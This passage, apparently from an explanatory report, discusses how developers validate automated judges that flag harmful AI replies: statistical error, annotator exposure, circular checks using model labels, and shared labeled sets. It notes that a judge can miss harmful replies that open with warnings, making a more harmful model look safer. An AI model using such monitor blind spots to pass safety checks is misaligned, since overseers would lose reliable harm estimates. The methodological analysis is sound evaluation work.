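Passed replies are mostly harmless, so reading them takes time but causes less distress per hour than reading flagged ones. When harm is rare, harmless replies also do more than harmful ones to make the corrected harm rate precise, because most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing exactly how often the judge raises a false alarm. If the judge in the weapons example is checked on 100 harmful and 100 harmless replies and scores a very large number of replies, Lee and colleagues' method gives a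 corrected harm rate of 5% with a standard error of about 2.8 points, which is too imprecise to be much use. Checking the judge on ten times as many harmful replies would barely reduce the error, but using ten times as many harmless ones would cut it to about 0.9 points.

A developer could therefore reduce people's exposure by checking fewer harmful replies and many more harmless ones. With 25 harmful and 1,000 harmless replies, the standard error would be about 1 point. But people would have to read many more replies in total, and 25 harmful replies may not reveal which forms of harm the judge misses.

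A random sample of about 1,050 replies would contain roughly 1,000 harmless ones and 50 harmful ones. If people have labeled all of them, the developer can estimate the harm rate directly from their labels, with a standard error of only 0.7 percentage points. Checking this judge would be worthwhile only if the developer then used it on many other models or versions.

#### A circular problem

Developers use automated judges partly so that people don't have to read the worst material. This leaves few human labels on that material to check the judge against, and those labels can be too mild if annotators skip items selectively. When a judge flags little harm, human review seems less necessary, but a judge that misses much of the harm would also flag little. CSAM is the extreme case, because few organizations may lawfully hold the examples.

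The cost of human labeling creates the same problem. Zhang, Peng and Loftin wanted separate labels for intention and other aspects of harm, but considered human labels too costly to collect at scale. They derived most of their reference labels from GPT-4.1's ratings and had people validate a sample, so Gemini's 16% partly measures its disagreement with another model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also gives cost as the reason nobody read the replies its first judge had passed.

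Hakimi's team did want to spare annotators, and one of their checks was also circular. They used a language model to discard comments that weren't about immigration, then had GPT-5.2 check 500 of the discarded comments for hostility. It found no hostile comments, but the team acknowledges that a human check would be stronger. Worker protection may therefore contribute to the shortage of human checks, but researchers who explain the shortage mostly cite cost.

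### Ways to reduce the reading

People can learn more from each hour of reading if they concentrate on replies where judges disagree, since at least one judge must be wrong, but they will miss the mistakes that judges share. Suppose two judges score 10,000 replies, disagree on 500 and both pass 9,000, 60 of which are harmful. People who read only the 500 disagreements will see none of those 60. If they also read a random 600 of the 9,000, they can expect to find about four harmful replies. The developer would then know there is a problem, but finding four is compatible with anything from about 16 to 150 harmful replies among the 9,000.

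Sending people the cases where the software is least certain has a similar weakness. In the TikTok study, classifiers trained on model labels made between 11% and 39% of their errors with more than 90% confidence, compared with 2% to 14% for classifiers trained on human labels. A reviewer who saw only the uncertain cases would miss many of these confident errors.

A small number of human labels can also be more useful alone than combined with machine labels. Baumann and colleagues found that 100 human labels alone produced false positives (apparent differences that weren't real) about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% for human and machine labels mixed without a statistical correction. Corrections reduced the false positives but sometimes made researchers miss many more real differences.

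Developers could also share sets of replies that people have already checked. If ten developers each needed the 42,000 readings above, a shared set would spare people 378,000 readings. A developer that changed its judge could test the new one on the same replies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* comes with a public set of 971 replies that most of its judges got wrong.

Sharing checked answers works less well when the model under test changes. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found that the same judge could be much better at grading one model's exam answers than another's. In biology, one judge's score on the measure described earlier (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. When Fiedler used one model's checked answers to correct the scores of both, one comparison favored the wrong model with high confidence.

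The same could happen with harm. Suppose model A is harmful 5% of the time and model B 6%, but B opens its harmful replies with warnings, so the judge catches 80% of A's harmful replies and only 40% of B's. If the developer corrects both scores using the judge's error rates on A, A gets 5% and B gets 2.8%, so the more harmful model appears to be the safer one. To avoid this, people would have to check some of each new model's replies, so the judge would spare them less reading.

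Developers may also disagree with a shared set's labels. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a safety classifier, argues that a common English benchmark labels many harmless prompts as harmful, making the classifier appear to miss more harmful prompts than it does. The classifier's makers have an interest in saying so, but they could be right. To settle such a dispute, people have to read the items again. A public set also becomes less useful if developers train their judges on it.

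*One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) recommends setting a separate threshold for each language for how uncertain software must be before it sends an item to a person, and budgeting for human review by language too. If too many items in a language go to people, the paper advises collecting more training data rather than accepting less certain decisions. This would make results fairer across languages. But the software will probably be least certain in languages with little data, where there may also be few people to share the reading.
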